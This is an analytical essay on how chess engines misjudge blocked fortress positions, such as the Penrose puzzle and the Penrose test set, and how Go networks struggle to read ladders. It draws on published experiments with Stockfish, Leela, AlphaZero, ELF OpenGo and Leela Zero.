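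Very long wins are a further risk, and people have also mistaken them for draws. Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in 1851 in which a knight seems to hold out against two bishops, and experts accepted it as a draw for more than a century. Tablebases show that the bishops win in 45 moves. An engine without a tablebase that searched 20 half-moves would probably have given a nearly constant score, which would have seemed to confirm the experts' error. The twelve test positions carry the same risk because their status rests on the analysis of Dvoretsky, who was very reliable but could not offer the certainty of a tablebase.

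Guid and Bratko recommend their test for correspondence chess and for composing studies, where a person has days to examine a position and can check what a flat score means. The test helps people work around the blind spot but does not change the engine, and Guid and Bratko do not claim that engines should run it during ordinary games.

### What a fortress detector would cost

Engine programmers have discussed detecting fortresses automatically for years. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Fortress* lists several forum threads, including one that Uri Blass started in January 2018 on replacing the evaluation with games the engine plays against itself. If game after game from a suspected fortress ends in a draw, the high score is probably wrong. This test has the same weakness as the flat-score test, because an engine that never considers the g4 breakthrough would draw against itself from that position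 too.

The usual argument against putting a fortress detector into Stockfish is that it isn't worth the extra complexity. Checking for entry squares and pawn breaks would slow every evaluation, though the vast majority have nothing to do with fortresses. False alarms would also lose points, because the engine would avoid some positions it could win.

By a rough calculation, an engine has little to gain from detecting fortresses. Suppose a perfect detector that doesn't slow the engine saves half a point in one game out of 500. That adds 0.001 points per game, which is worth about 0.7 Elo between equal opponents. If the score of a single game has a standard deviation of 0.3, developers would need roughly 360,000 games before a gain of that size was two standard errors above zero. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts the improvement from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 17, after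 14 months of work, at about 46 Elo, and notes that the project tests more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. A change that gained less than one Elo point and noticeably slowed the engine would probably not be adopted.

Crystal is a Stockfish derivative whose developer prioritised recognising fortresses and pruning less aggressively, although this made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play. It is therefore more suitable for analysing unusual positions than for winning tournaments.

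If Stockfish lacks knowledge of fortresses because adding it would take too many resources, its errors in them are partly a result of what its developers optimise for. They measure success in games won against other engines, and fortresses decide few of those. Critics reply that a special detector would fix only one symptom, because the evaluator would still judge positions piece by piece. Both views can be true, since the evaluator can lack this knowledge whatever resources it would take to add.

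### Networks that learn from results

Guid and Bratko thought it possible, though unproven, that Monte Carlo tree search would detect fortresses. In 2012, programs of that type usually evaluated a position by playing quick games from it to the end, and many of those games would be drawn in a fortress. Leela Chess Zero uses a Monte Carlo search without such games. If it recognises fortresses, this is more likely due to its training on self-play games. When both sides shuffle until the fifty-move rule ends a game, the value head learns from a draw, however many extra pieces one side had. A formula based on material has no such training signal, but Leela gets it only for the kinds of fortress that self-play produces.

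Steingrimsson's 2021 fortress test targeted engines of this type. Zahavy and colleagues later included six of his positions in a challenge set for AlphaZero. In one of them, White is to move with a bishop, a knight and two pawns against two bishops and three pawns, and can draw. They comment that human players know the resulting fortress, but that the added material makes it "strangely difficult to visualise". In another, White has a queen with no mobility and can't break Black's defence. Positions like the first are harder than the finished fortresses in Guid and Bratko's experiment, because the engine must recognise the fortress before it exists and in an unfamiliar setting.

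*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) makes the strongest published claim for Leela's networks, that its transformer models detect fortresses that traditional engines struggle with. This is plausible because a transformer relates distant squares directly and a fortress depends on the whole board. An open file on one side of the board, for example, matters only if a rook can reach it from the other side.

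The evidence for fortresses comes from one position, in game 189 of the 23rd Computer Chess Championship's rapid tournament. Leela, with a 190-million-parameter transformer, built a fortress from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. Monroe and Chalmers gave the position to their larger network, CF-240M, without any search. Its policy head gave a 92.8% probability to the only move that draws, a king move to g7. Its value head gave the defender a 2.2% chance of winning, 76.3% of drawing and 21.5% of losing. Stockfish scored the position at +7 for the attacker after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that +3 already corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%. They don't name the Stockfish version or the search depth.

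On that position, the network came much closer to the truth with a single evaluation than Stockfish did after a huge search. But Monroe and Chalmers chose the example from a game that had gone well for Leela, and one success doesn't show how often the network would succeed. They also did not test a similar position that was not a draw, such as the same one with one entry square left open. A network that had learned to predict a draw whenever the pawns are locked would get their example right but the altered position wrong.

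Monroe and Chalmers did make that kind of comparison for a different theme. In another game, Leela trapped a white rook by advancing a pawn to b4. CF-240M gave this move a probability of 37% and Black a 40.3% chance of winning. They then removed the white pawn on b2, which lets the rook escape. The probability of the move fell to 4.76% and Black's winning chance to 17.1%, even though the change left Black a pawn better off. The network's output therefore changed in the right direction when the rook was no longer trapped. A similar pair of positions for the fortress would have made that claim much stronger.

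The example also doesn't show that transformers are responsible, because it compares a Leela network with Stockfish, and the two differ in size, training and search as well as architecture. An older convolutional Leela network might have found the king move too. The paper's controlled experiments compare three ways of encoding the squares' positions in a small transformer and measure accuracy over ordinary positions. The best encoding raised the share of correctly predicted results from 89.11% to 89.53%. Fortresses are so rare that a network could improve on them a great deal, or not at all, without changing that figure.

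The later *Chessformer* paper has a better pair of networks for testing the 2024 claim. Monroe and colleagues matched Leela with a 191-million-parameter transformer against Leela with a 195-million-parameter convolutional network, playing 2,000 games at each of three time limits. The transformer version was stronger by 105 to 112 Elo. They also designed the transformer's attention to adapt to the position, partly because distant squares have less to do with each other when the pawns are locked. But Elo measures general playing strength, and better openings or tactics could account for the whole gain. A direct test would run both networks on the same fortresses and twins.

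### Stockfish and Leela since 2025

A game from April 2025 shows that the two engines still differed. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a computer cup match in which Stockfish, playing White against Leela, rated its win as practically certain. It had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, was attacking the king and was about to win another pawn. On move 47 Leela gave up its queen by capturing on f5. After a white pawn recaptured, White's queen and rooks had no squares where they could enter Black's position.

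Stockfish moved its heavy pieces around for more than 30 moves. On move 83 it began giving up its rooks to break the barrier, which The Spectator calls the only try. It then advanced a pawn twice, one square each time. These captures and pawn moves restarted the fifty-move count but did not open a way in. The remaining black pieces covered every square the queen needed, and the game ended in an agreed draw on move 132.

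The Spectator gives no version number for either engine, no search depth and no exact score, so the game can't be compared directly with the earlier results. The game shows that Leela in 2025 could find a queen sacrifice that leads to a fortress during play, and that Stockfish could still miss one. It doesn't show how often either happens, because chess columnists pick games for their beauty. Stockfish also won the match, which fits the argument that fortresses lose it few points overall.

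The better evidence about the 2026 versions is how they were made. If the Leela network that rescored Stockfish 19's training positions assigns low scores to fortresses, Stockfish's training now includes the correction, at least for fortresses that appear among those positions. But Stockfish's much smaller network may not be able to reproduce an evaluation that depends on the whole board. A useful test would have Stockfish 19 and the Leela network that labelled its data evaluate the same fortresses and twins without search. If Leela separated them and Stockfish did not, the distinction would have been lost in training Stockfish on Leela's scores. If both failed, the labels themselves would be wrong.

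## The Penrose position and what training on it showed

The best-known fortress in computer chess reached the public in the Telegraph in March 2017. The newspaper reported that the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose had founded an institute to study human consciousness, and it printed a chess puzzle that the institute had designed to defeat computers. White, to move, has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. (Chess programs can load the position as 8/p7/kpP5/qrp1b3/rpP2b2/pP4b1/P3K3/8, White to move.) If a queen counts as 9 pawns, a rook as 5 and a bishop as 3, Black is ahead by the equivalent of 29 pawns. With sensible play, the game is a draw.

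### Why Black can't win

Black can move only the bishops. Black's own pieces and pawns block the queen and both rooks. Every black pawn is blocked and has nothing to capture. The only empty square next to the king is b7, which White's pawn on c6 guards.

A bishop always stays on squares of one colour, and all three black bishops are on dark squares. They can't attack White's four pawns, which are all on light squares, or check a king on a light square. From any light square it can reach, the white king can step diagonally to another, so White always has a safe move. Analysts use closed sets like this one to prove a fortress. The locked pieces stay where they are and the white king stays on light squares, whatever the bishops do.

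White has seven legal moves in the Penrose position, and four of them draw. Those four are king moves, all to light squares because the bishops guard every dark square around e2. The other three moves lose, according to Zahavy and colleagues. Capturing either rook lets the queen out. Advancing the c-pawn gives up control of b7 and puts the pawn on a dark square, where a bishop can take it.

The institute claimed that White could even win. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) gives a line that ends in checkmate on White's seventh move, but it works only if Black moves the bishops out of the way and then walks the king into the mate.

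### What the engines calculated

Three engines of the time scored the position as hopeless for White. ChessBase reported that Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead and that Houdini 5.01, after searching 34 half-moves, put Black 24.91 ahead. Doggers reported in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that Stockfish 8 put Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes. All three scores are within about four pawns of Black's material advantage.

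The institute's explanation was that three bishops create more possibilities than all the computers on earth could search. There are that many sequences of moves, but they keep returning to the same small set of positions. The three bishops share 26 dark squares and the white king can reach 23 light ones, which makes about 60,000 arrangements. A contributor to *Penrose Puzzle*, a thread on a forum for engine programmers, pointed out that the position amounts to three bishops against a king. A program that first worked out which pieces could ever move could build a complete table of results in about a tenth of a second.

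When ChessBase removed two of the three bishops, Fritz 13 found the draw in seconds, but with only one removed, it did not find the draw in a reasonable time. Zahavy and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tried variations of the position on a web version of Stockfish. The material leads in the table are calculated from the usual piece values.

| Black's pieces, besides the king and five locked pawns | Black's lead in pawns | Stockfish's verdict |
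|---|---|---|
| Three rooks, one bishop | 19 | Correct |
| Three rooks, two bishops | 22 | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop | 23 | Correct |
| Queen, two rooks, two bishops | 26 | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, three extra pawns | 26 | Correct |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, four extra pawns | 27 | Wrong |

The amount of search needed explains Stockfish's errors better than the size of the material lead does. One bishop and the white king have about 600 arrangements, while two bishops and the king have about 7,500. Extra pawns that can still move also lengthen the search, because every pawn move restarts the fifty-move count. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that Stockfish misjudges positions once the material lead passes some threshold, but in the table it was wrong at a lead of 22 and right at 23.

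If that is right, the correct verdicts don't show that Stockfish recognised a fortress. Its evaluator probably overrated Black in all six positions, and in three of them the search went deep enough to replace the score with a draw. But these trials were informal. Zahavy and colleagues say the web version did not run at full strength, and one of their comments says it missed a checkmate in five moves, which suggests a very shallow search.

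### Penrose's claim and ChessBase's reply

Penrose has argued for decades that human thinking is not entirely algorithmic, so no computer could reproduce all of it. He suspects that quantum effects in the brain are involved. The puzzle was meant to provide evidence. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes his explanation that a chess computer "just assumes a black win" because of the number of pieces, whereas a person quickly sees otherwise. The institute invited people to send in their solutions and describe how they found them, and hoped to scan the brains of the fastest solvers.

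The Penrose position shows that the engines of 2017 lacked an ability that an average club player has. But it gives no reason to think that this ability is beyond computers in general, because a table of 60,000 positions is an ordinary computation.

Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, objected even to the modest claim. He accepted that engines score the position as lost, but argued that an engine playing White would easily draw by moving its king back and forth. If so, the engine plays the position correctly despite misjudging it. Friedel admitted that he had not tested whether older engines might capture a rook. Five days later, in *Computer chess history* (2017), he wrote without that reservation that any chess program would hold the draw. Datta repeated the claim in a newspaper column, *CHESS#1244*.

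None of them reports a test game, but the claim is plausible for engines like Stockfish. After White takes a rook, the queen gets out and Black soon wins more material or gives mate. A search of modest depth will find this and score the capture below the king moves.

### The Levy game

Friedel's precedent was the 1979 game between Levy and Chess 4.8, which he had helped to arrange while working for the German television station ZDF. The station brought Levy to a Hamburg studio that February. The program ran on a computer in Minneapolis and made its moves through a robot arm.

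Levy sacrificed a rook unsoundly and soon had a lost position. Then the program lost its queen for a rook through a horizon effect. It needed to detect the danger at move 26 or 27, but its normal search reached only move 29. It missed the decisive reply, a quiet rook move at move 30, because it searched only checks and captures beyond its normal depth.

After 73 moves, Levy had a queen and Chess 4.8, playing Black, had a single pawn about to reach c2. The program's evaluation put it nine pawns behind. Theorists have regarded this ending as a draw since the 1860s if the attacking king is far enough away. Black keeps the king near the corner square a1, and if the queen captures the pawn while the king is in the corner, Black has no legal move and the game is drawn by stalemate. Chess 4.8 contained none of this theory and found the moves by search. The game ended in a draw on move 89, when the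 position occurred for the third time.

The program's wrong score did not lead it to a bad move because the same error applied to all the good moves. A program that evaluates its position as nine pawns behind will still choose stalemate over losing its last pawn, and both were only a few moves away. In the Penrose position, the four king moves all get roughly the same bad score and the three losing moves should get worse ones, so an engine should play one of the four.

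### A position where the wrong score loses

In W. E. Rudolph's study, the error does affect the choice of move, and Friedel considered the study a much better test. White has two bishops against two rooks and a bishop, with all sixteen pawns still on the board. The only move that draws is 1.Ba4+, which gives up a bishop so that White can build a wall of pawns.

If Black declines the bishop and moves the king to c4, White checks again from b3 and repeats the position. If Black takes the bishop, pawn checks force the black king back to d7 and then to the back rank. There it can take the other bishop, but White's next move completes the wall. *Stockfish struggles under this beautiful artistic puzzle*, by ssancheh, gives the full line. As in the Penrose position, every white pawn ends up on a light square, and Black's remaining bishop moves on dark squares.

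By the usual piece values, White starts seven pawns behind and ends thirteen behind. White completes the wall on the eleventh half-move, a depth any modern engine can search. An engine that evaluates positions by material therefore finds the right line but scores it below one that keeps the bishops, and rejects it. Searching deeper helps only if the search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule.

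Sources disagree about the study's origin. Irving Chernev's book *Chessboard Magic!* printed it as anonymous in 1943, and Hans Kmoch later gave its source as the French magazine *La Stratégie*, which carried it in April 1912. The chess historian Edward Winter traced it to the March 1911 issue of *The Chess Amateur*, so the usual date of 1912 is a year late. The study is a composition, although Zahavy and colleagues list it as a game between Rudolph and an unknown player. In March 1992, Friedel published it in a magazine as a challenge for computers.

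### When people see a fortress that isn't there

Friedel's articles drew a letter from Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. As ChessBase reported in April 2017, Illescas proposed treating a position as drawn when several of the best moves have identical, stable scores, much as Guid and Bratko had done in 2012. He also sent a fortress study of his own, in which White gives up a rook for a knight, closes the position with a pawn move and brings the king across to guard the open file.

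Illescas, a strong grandmaster with a background in computer science, had composed an earlier version in 2006 and wrongly judged it to be a fortress. He believed that the same sacrifice drew there, but Black can ignore the offered rook and bring the other rook round towards h1.

Readers of the article raised a similar example, a 1981 study by Paul Lamford in which White has to win with an army stuck behind a wall of pawns. One reader, JoshuaVGreen, argued that a person would probably judge both Illescas's and Lamford's positions drawn and an engine would evaluate both as won, so each would be right once. He added, without giving figures, that false fortresses are probably much more common than real ones, which would make the engine's default the better one. The Penrose position avoids this difficulty because its proof is so short, but in many blocked positions, proving that the extra pieces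 can never get through is harder than applying the rule once that is known.

### The 53 positions

Zahavy and colleagues turned the puzzle into an experiment in 2023, with a collection that they call the Penrose set. It has 53 positions:

- the 2017 position and 16 variations of it;
- a second blocked position by Penrose and 11 variations;
- 18 blocked positions that the team composed;
- 6 fortresses and related positions from earlier collections.

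Some variations change the result. Removing one black bishop from the second Penrose position lets the white king collect two pawns and win, while removing a different one lets the black king escape and White loses. These variations are twins in the sense used earlier.

The engine has to predict the result on a scale where 0 is a loss, 0.5 a draw and 1 a win. It solves a position if its evaluation after searching is within 0.25 of the true result, so anything from 0.25 to 0.75 counts as a draw. An engine that defended the Penrose position perfectly but scored it as lost would get no credit, because the test measures only the evaluation. It therefore doesn't address Friedel's objection.

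According to the paper's solutions, 46 of the 53 positions are draws. A program that always answered "draw" would solve 86.8% of the set. The paper doesn't give this baseline, but some of its results look different when compared with it.

### Training AlphaZero on the positions

Ordinary AlphaZero solved 3.64% of the set with a million visits per position. To find out why, Zahavy and colleagues trained another version that started half of its games from the normal opening position and half from puzzle positions. They did not give it the solutions, so it had to learn from the results of playing the positions against itself. KataGo's developers have since tried a similar approach for some weaknesses in Go.

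The first column below shows which puzzle positions were available as starting points in training.

| Starting positions | Tested on | Solved | Always answering "draw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole set | 3.64% | 86.8% |
| Whole set | Whole set | 96.23% (51 of 53) | 86.8% |
| 36 chosen at random | The other 17 | 88.24% (15 of 17) | about 87% |
| 36, with the 2017 position and its variations left out | Those 17 | 11.76% (2 of 17) | 88.24% (15 of 17) |
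| Whole set, with more exploration and varied half-move clocks | Whole set | 100% | 86.8% |

AlphaZero can learn the right values for these positions. To score 51 out of 53, it must have got at least five of the seven non-drawn positions right, so it had learned more than to predict a draw every time. Zahavy and colleagues also looked at its values for individual moves in the 2017 position. The ordinary version gave all the legal moves about the same probability. Its value head predicted a win, but the search changed the prediction to a loss. The retrained version scored the king moves as draws and the others as losses, even before searching.

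This also casts some doubt on Friedel's claim that any program would hold the draw. A program with no preference among the seven legal moves would pick a losing one three times in seven. Zahavy and colleagues don't report which move the ordinary AlphaZero would have chosen after its search, so the doubt applies only to what its network had learned.

The 88.24% score on the random split is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the 17 test positions differed from a training position by a bishop or two, and always answering "draw" would have scored about as well. A network could get this score by learning the general rule, remembering very similar boards, or becoming biased towards answering "draw" on crowded boards.

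The fourth row separates these explanations better. Here AlphaZero trained on the second Penrose position, the composed blocked positions and the other fortresses, 36 positions in all, 31 of them draws. It then solved two of the 17 test positions, which were the 2017 position and its variations. Calling every blocked position a draw would have solved 15. Whatever AlphaZero had learned about the other fortresses did not carry over to this one, although a club player who understood why the others hold would see at once that this one does too.

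That is the most direct evidence in the paper for a missing concept, but it comes from one family of positions. The 17 boards share the same locked corner, so a network that misjudges one will probably misjudge most of the others, which makes the result closer to one failure than to fifteen independent ones. Zahavy and colleagues don't report the reverse experiment, in which AlphaZero would train on the 2017 family and be tested on the second Penrose position. Thirty-six starting positions is also a small training set, and training on hundreds of different walls might produce a more general skill.

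The last row includes three successive changes. The team first let games start from later stages of the multi-move puzzles in its other collection, the Challenge set, and then made the choice of moves more random during the first 15 moves of a game. These two changes raised the Challenge score from 76.47% to 94.11% but left the Penrose score at 96.23%. Finally, the team started the positions with the half-move clock, which counts towards the fifty-move rule, at 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 instead of always at 0.

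The clock runs to 100, so a game that starts at 80 is only 20 half-moves from the draw, and self-play soon reaches it. Once the network predicts a draw at 80, a game that starts at 60 only has to reach 80 to get a correct evaluation, and correct evaluations can spread back towards 0 in the same way. The score rose to 100%, a gain of only two positions.

Zahavy and colleagues concluded that nothing about the Penrose positions is beyond computation. Ordinary self-play almost never produces such positions, and AlphaZero generalises poorly to them from the positions it does see. Their conclusion answers Penrose's stronger claim, but AlphaZero still differs from human players, who can recognise that a position is blocked without first playing it thousands of times.

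### Two scores for the same engine

Elsewhere in the paper, AlphaZero solves 40.88% of the Penrose set, compared with 3.64% in the table, with a million visits in both cases. Zahavy and colleagues don't explain the gap, but they describe two training setups. The experiments in the table used a fast configuration, which finishes in less than a day and produces a much weaker player. The 40.88% figure comes from the full configuration, which takes a week and uses four times as many positions in each update.

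The training setup is the only stated difference between the two tests, and it may explain most of the gap. The pass mark could have magnified the setup's effect. If the weaker network typically scored drawn positions just below 0.25 and the stronger one just above it, a small improvement in the values would turn many failures into solutions.

The two tests may also have used slightly different sets. A single engine run on 53 positions can't score 3.64%, but two correct answers out of 55 would give that score. Similarly, the Challenge scores in the same table are all multiples of one seventeenth, although the set contains 15 puzzles. Some of these results may come from earlier versions of the collections.

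The rise from 3.64% to 96.23% came from a weak, fast configuration of AlphaZero. The full version started from about 41%, and Zahavy and colleagues don't report training it on the puzzles. The fast configuration also transferred poorly to the 2017 family, but a stronger network might have done better.

### More time and a team of players

The team also ran conventional engines on the set, with two minutes and then 20 minutes per position. The AlphaZero versions, all from the full configuration, had one million and 100 million visits, which took about the same time.

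| Engine | Shorter search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.44% | 32.23% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.48% | 58.49% |
| AlphaZero | 40.88% | 45.28% |
| Diverse team, main player only | 40.88% | 50.31% |
| Diverse team, player selected by a rule | 41.51% | 49.69% |
| Diverse team, any player correct | 43.4% | 54.72% |

Every score is below the 86.8% that always answering "draw" would get, partly because most of the positions were chosen to be draws that look like wins. The scores also show how strongly these engines associate extra material with winning.

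Stockfish 15 solved about eight more positions when it searched ten times as long, which suggests that part of its trouble was a horizon effect. AlphaZero solved only two or three more with a hundred times as many visits, and Stockfish 8 solved one more with more search. Crystal, a Stockfish derivative with code for detecting fortresses, solved nearly as many positions in two minutes as Stockfish 15 did in 20. When both searched for 20 minutes, their totals differed by one.

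The last three rows describe the paper's main subject, a team of ten AlphaZero players that share one network, with an extra input to identify the player. All but the main player earn a bonus in training if their pieces tend to stand on different squares from those of their most similar teammate. The bonus falls to zero once the players differ by a set amount, so they still have good reason to win. Together, the ten play as many training games as a single AlphaZero. Zahavy and colleagues hoped that players with different habits would see a wider range of positions in training, so that an unusual position would be more familiar to at least one of them.

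The gains on the Penrose set were small. With the longer search, the main player solved between two and three more positions than AlphaZero. Selecting a player by a rule that doesn't use the solution was no better than always using the main one. After all the players have searched, the rule keeps those whose values are close to the highest and picks the most cautious of them.

The last row uses a looser standard, counting a position as solved if any of the ten players is right. Applying this standard requires knowing the answer. There are only three possible answers, so when the ten players disagree, one will sometimes be right by luck. Even so, this added only two or three positions to the main player's score.

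According to Zahavy and colleagues, some of the players solved both of Penrose's own positions without training on them, while AlphaZero did not. That would be a real case of a network handling an unfamiliar wall, though a value of 0.26, almost midway between a loss and a draw, would have been enough to pass. The researchers trained only one AlphaZero and one diverse team in the full configuration, so a difference of two or three positions could be due to chance in training. The diverse team had a clearer advantage in other tests. The team solved 77.57% of 200 difficult puzzles from computer chess enthusiasts, against 66.03% for AlphaZero, and was about 50 Elo stronger in matches when it could choose a suitable player for each opening.

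These results are from 2023, and Stockfish 15 was released in 2022. Stockfish 19 has a different network, so it could score quite differently on the same set. A new test would be more informative if every drawn position were paired with a very similar winnable one, because an engine that always answered "draw" would then score only 50%.

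## Ladders: a forced chase across the whole board

*Ladders* come up often in Go, unlike fully blocked positions in chess. Wang and colleagues note that ladders are often the first tactic a beginner learns, yet networks trained through self-play to beat professionals still misjudged them.

### How the chase works

Suppose Black has a stone on E5, and White has stones on D5, D6, E4 and F5. (Go players letter the columns from the left, leaving out I, and number the rows from the bottom.) The black stone is in atari, with its last liberty on E6. Black tries to escape:

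| Player | Move | Liberties of the black group afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Black | E6 | E7, F6 |
| White | E7 | F6 |
| Black | F6 | F7, G6 |
| White | G6 | F7 |
| Black | F7 | F8, G7 |
| White | F8 | G7 |
| Black | G7 | G8, H7 |
| White | H7 | G8 |

Each side has only one sensible move at every turn. Black must extend or lose the group, and White must fill the correct one of two liberties. If White answers E6 with F6, for example, Black extends to E7 and gets away with three liberties. Every four moves, the same shape reappears one point higher and one point to the right. If nothing is in the way, the chase reaches the edge of the board, where Black can't gain a second liberty by extending, and White captures the whole group.

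If there is a black stone on Q16, near the opposite corner, Black connects to it by playing P16 on the 41st move of the chase. The group then has three liberties, so White's next move no longer puts it in atari. The white stones along the ladder also have few liberties, and Black can often attack two of them at once. Go players call the stone on Q16 a *ladder breaker*. If it were white, the ladder would work. Whether Black should play E6 at the start therefore depends on the colour of one stone 11 columns away.

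Few players read out all 41 moves. In MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, John Fairbairn says that people mostly use a "rule of six", because only stones in a diagonal strip six points wide can affect the ladder. If the first stone along the strip belongs to the defender, the ladder usually fails. If it belongs to the attacker, or the strip is empty, the ladder usually works. When several stones lie in the strip, the player may have to read out the moves. A 4-dan amateur in the same thread wasn't sure what the rule was, so strong players evidently have other ways of reading ladders.

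Ladders are a good place to look for a concept gap because a simple rule settles most of them, and changing the colour of one distant stone produces a nearly identical position with the opposite result.

### Why engines find it hard

AlphaGo Zero and the programs that copied its design use networks made of *residual blocks*, each with two convolutional layers. Information moves at most one point per layer in any direction, including diagonally, so at most two points per block. It takes about five blocks for the stone on Q16 to influence the network's judgment of the area around E5, and about nine for a ladder that runs from corner to corner.

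A network with 20 blocks can therefore cover the distance, but it also has to learn what information to pass on. A contributor to MikeKyle's thread, moha, explains that the network would have to work out which stone is nearest along one diagonal and whether it is nearer than an opposing stone on the next diagonal. This takes several layers working together, and moha suspects that it is close to the limit of what a network can learn through ordinary training.

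Experiments with small networks in the winter of 2017–18 suggest that distance is not the main obstacle. A programmer trained networks of three or four blocks to mark every stone caught in a ladder, and the networks solved ladders up to about ten points long, close to the furthest they could reach. Similar networks failed to learn long ladders when trained to predict the next move in human games. The programmer suspected that the games contained too little information about why a ladder works. Good players seldom start a ladder that fails, so a network can usually predict the outcome just from seeing that a player has started one.

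Ladders are also hard for search, which has to follow a single line for many moves. If 10% of visits left the ladder at each move to examine something else, only about 21 of 1,600 would get through all 41 moves to the ladder breaker on Q16. If 20% left at each move, the expected number would be below one. Fewer visits are needed if the network predicts the outcome correctly partway along, but a wrong evaluation in the middle of the ladder can stop the search early. A ladder that begins ten moves into another variation is harder still, since few visits reach its first move.

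### AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo

The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had two hand-made input features that identified ladder captures and escapes, so it did not have to learn ladders from experience. DeepMind left these features out of AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to show that a program could reach top strength without such help. AlphaGo Zero did learn ladders, but only late in training, according to DeepMind.

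*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) studied ladders in Facebook's open version of AlphaZero. It reported that the main network, which had 20 blocks and trained on about 20 million self-play games, learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them.

An earlier version of the program won all 20 games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. It used about 80,000 search visits per move, while its opponents had no time limit. During some games, its estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped, which Tian and colleagues took as a sign of weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage at those moments but couldn't keep it. A program can evidently be far stronger than any human overall and still be worse at ladders than many amateurs.

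The team assembled 100 ladder scenarios and tested the network on them at different stages of training. The forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released* quotes the main findings. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, stayed the same. It got worse after the team lowered the rate, then recovered. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move helped, but the program still made mistakes.

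Facebook AI (2019) suggested that the network probably learns ladders by brute force, one length at a time, and can't generalise from individual examples. If so, a network that had learned ladders of ten steps might still fail at twelve. The temporary decline fits this explanation, since a general rule should be less fragile than separately learned cases. But with only 100 scenarios, the standard error of a score can be as large as five percentage points, so small changes between versions mean little. Testing the scenarios by length would be more informative. If the network learns by brute force, its longest reliable ladder should grow gradually during training, whereas a network that had found the general rule should improve at many lengths at about the same time.

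### Leela Zero and the shared blindness

Players noticed the same weakness in Leela Zero, which reproduced AlphaGo Zero's design. In January 2018, Uberdude, in *Leela Zero Stuck*, pointed to an online game in which it had trouble with ladders against a human. Uberdude estimated its strength at about 1 dan, the level of a good club player, so it was not yet superhuman.

Another contributor had expected the network to discover through self-play that it couldn't judge long ladders, and to avoid them. Bill Spight, a regular on the forum, suggested why it hadn't. If neither copy of the program can tell whether a ladder works, neither will play it out, and the answer will never appear in the training games. He added that the program might still learn eventually, and that two human players who couldn't judge ladders would have the same problem.

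Others in the thread thought some ladders should appear in self-play, because the side that is behind has a reason to gamble on one. A contributor called kwhyte replied that the first few steps would often appear, but a complete long ladder would take a lot of luck. When a player abandons a ladder a third of the way across the board, the result is bad whether or not the ladder would have worked. The network could then learn never to abandon a ladder, instead of learning not to start one that fails.

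AlphaGo Zero's late progress fits the milder form of Spight's conjecture, in which shared blindness delays learning but doesn't prevent it. The conjecture also helps explain why a network might fall back on a default answer. According to Uberdude, Leela Zero at one stage tended to treat ladders as working, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat them as failing. Both programs used nearly the same training method, so their opposite tendencies look more like default answers than the result of reading the board.

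Some of the guessing may have come from how the Leela Zero project chose its networks. As moha explained in MikeKyle's thread, volunteers' computers played matches between new and old versions and abandoned a match if the early results were lopsided. Games that ended quickly, including many games with an early ladder, therefore counted for more than long ones. For a time, the program's preference for ladders swung back and forth between versions.

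### Seven networks on the same ladder

In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the Australian 3-dan amateur xela reports the most detailed trial by a player. The trial compared seven Leela Zero networks, from early ones with 5 blocks to a late one with 40, on four positions. Each of the 28 tests used a search of 2,000 visits.

The positions came from a complicated corner opening in which White can start a ladder that runs to the upper right. In the first position, White has two stones there, so the ladder works. In the second, the stones in the other three corners have the opposite colour, so the ladder fails. xela tested each position twice, once with White deciding whether to start the ladder and once with Black deciding whether to run.

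The table shows the tests with White to move. The two middle columns give the probability that each network's policy assigned to starting the ladder, before any search.

| Network | Blocks | Policy when the ladder works | Policy when it fails | Right move after search when it works | Right move after search when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | No | Yes |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | Yes | Yes |
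| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | Yes | Yes |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | Yes | No |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | Yes | No |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | Yes | No |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | Yes | Yes |

The policy in the first six networks gave the ladder almost the same probability whether or not it worked. The 15-block and 20-block networks were confident that White should start it, but their confidence evidently didn't depend on the far corner. Only the 40-block network distinguished the two positions, and it did so by a wide margin. When Black had to respond to the working ladder, this network correctly spent no visits on running.

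The small networks did better than the medium-sized ones in the second position because their search compensated for the policy. Network 57 examined the ladder for about 500 visits before preferring another move. Network 45's correct answer is weaker evidence of this because it chose the same corner move, C3, in both positions. Given a million visits in the first position, it still spent 967,909 on C3 and only 13,831 on the ladder.

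Network 116 shows how a better policy can make the search worse. It assigned Black's attempt to run a probability of only 6%, so the search gave that move 34 visits. Those visits followed the ladder about halfway across the board, where the network estimated White's winning chance at 79%. The search then turned to other moves before reaching the ladder breaker. The medium-sized networks also got the working ladder right with Black to move, but so would a network that evaluated every ladder as working.

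The 40-block network may have succeeded because it was larger or because it came from later in training. Uberdude suggested moving the ladder breaker sideways one point at a time to see whether the network's answer changed at exactly the right place. This would test whether the network had learned only that a black stone in the upper right is generally good for Black in such ladders. xela liked the idea and had already cautioned that more positions were needed.

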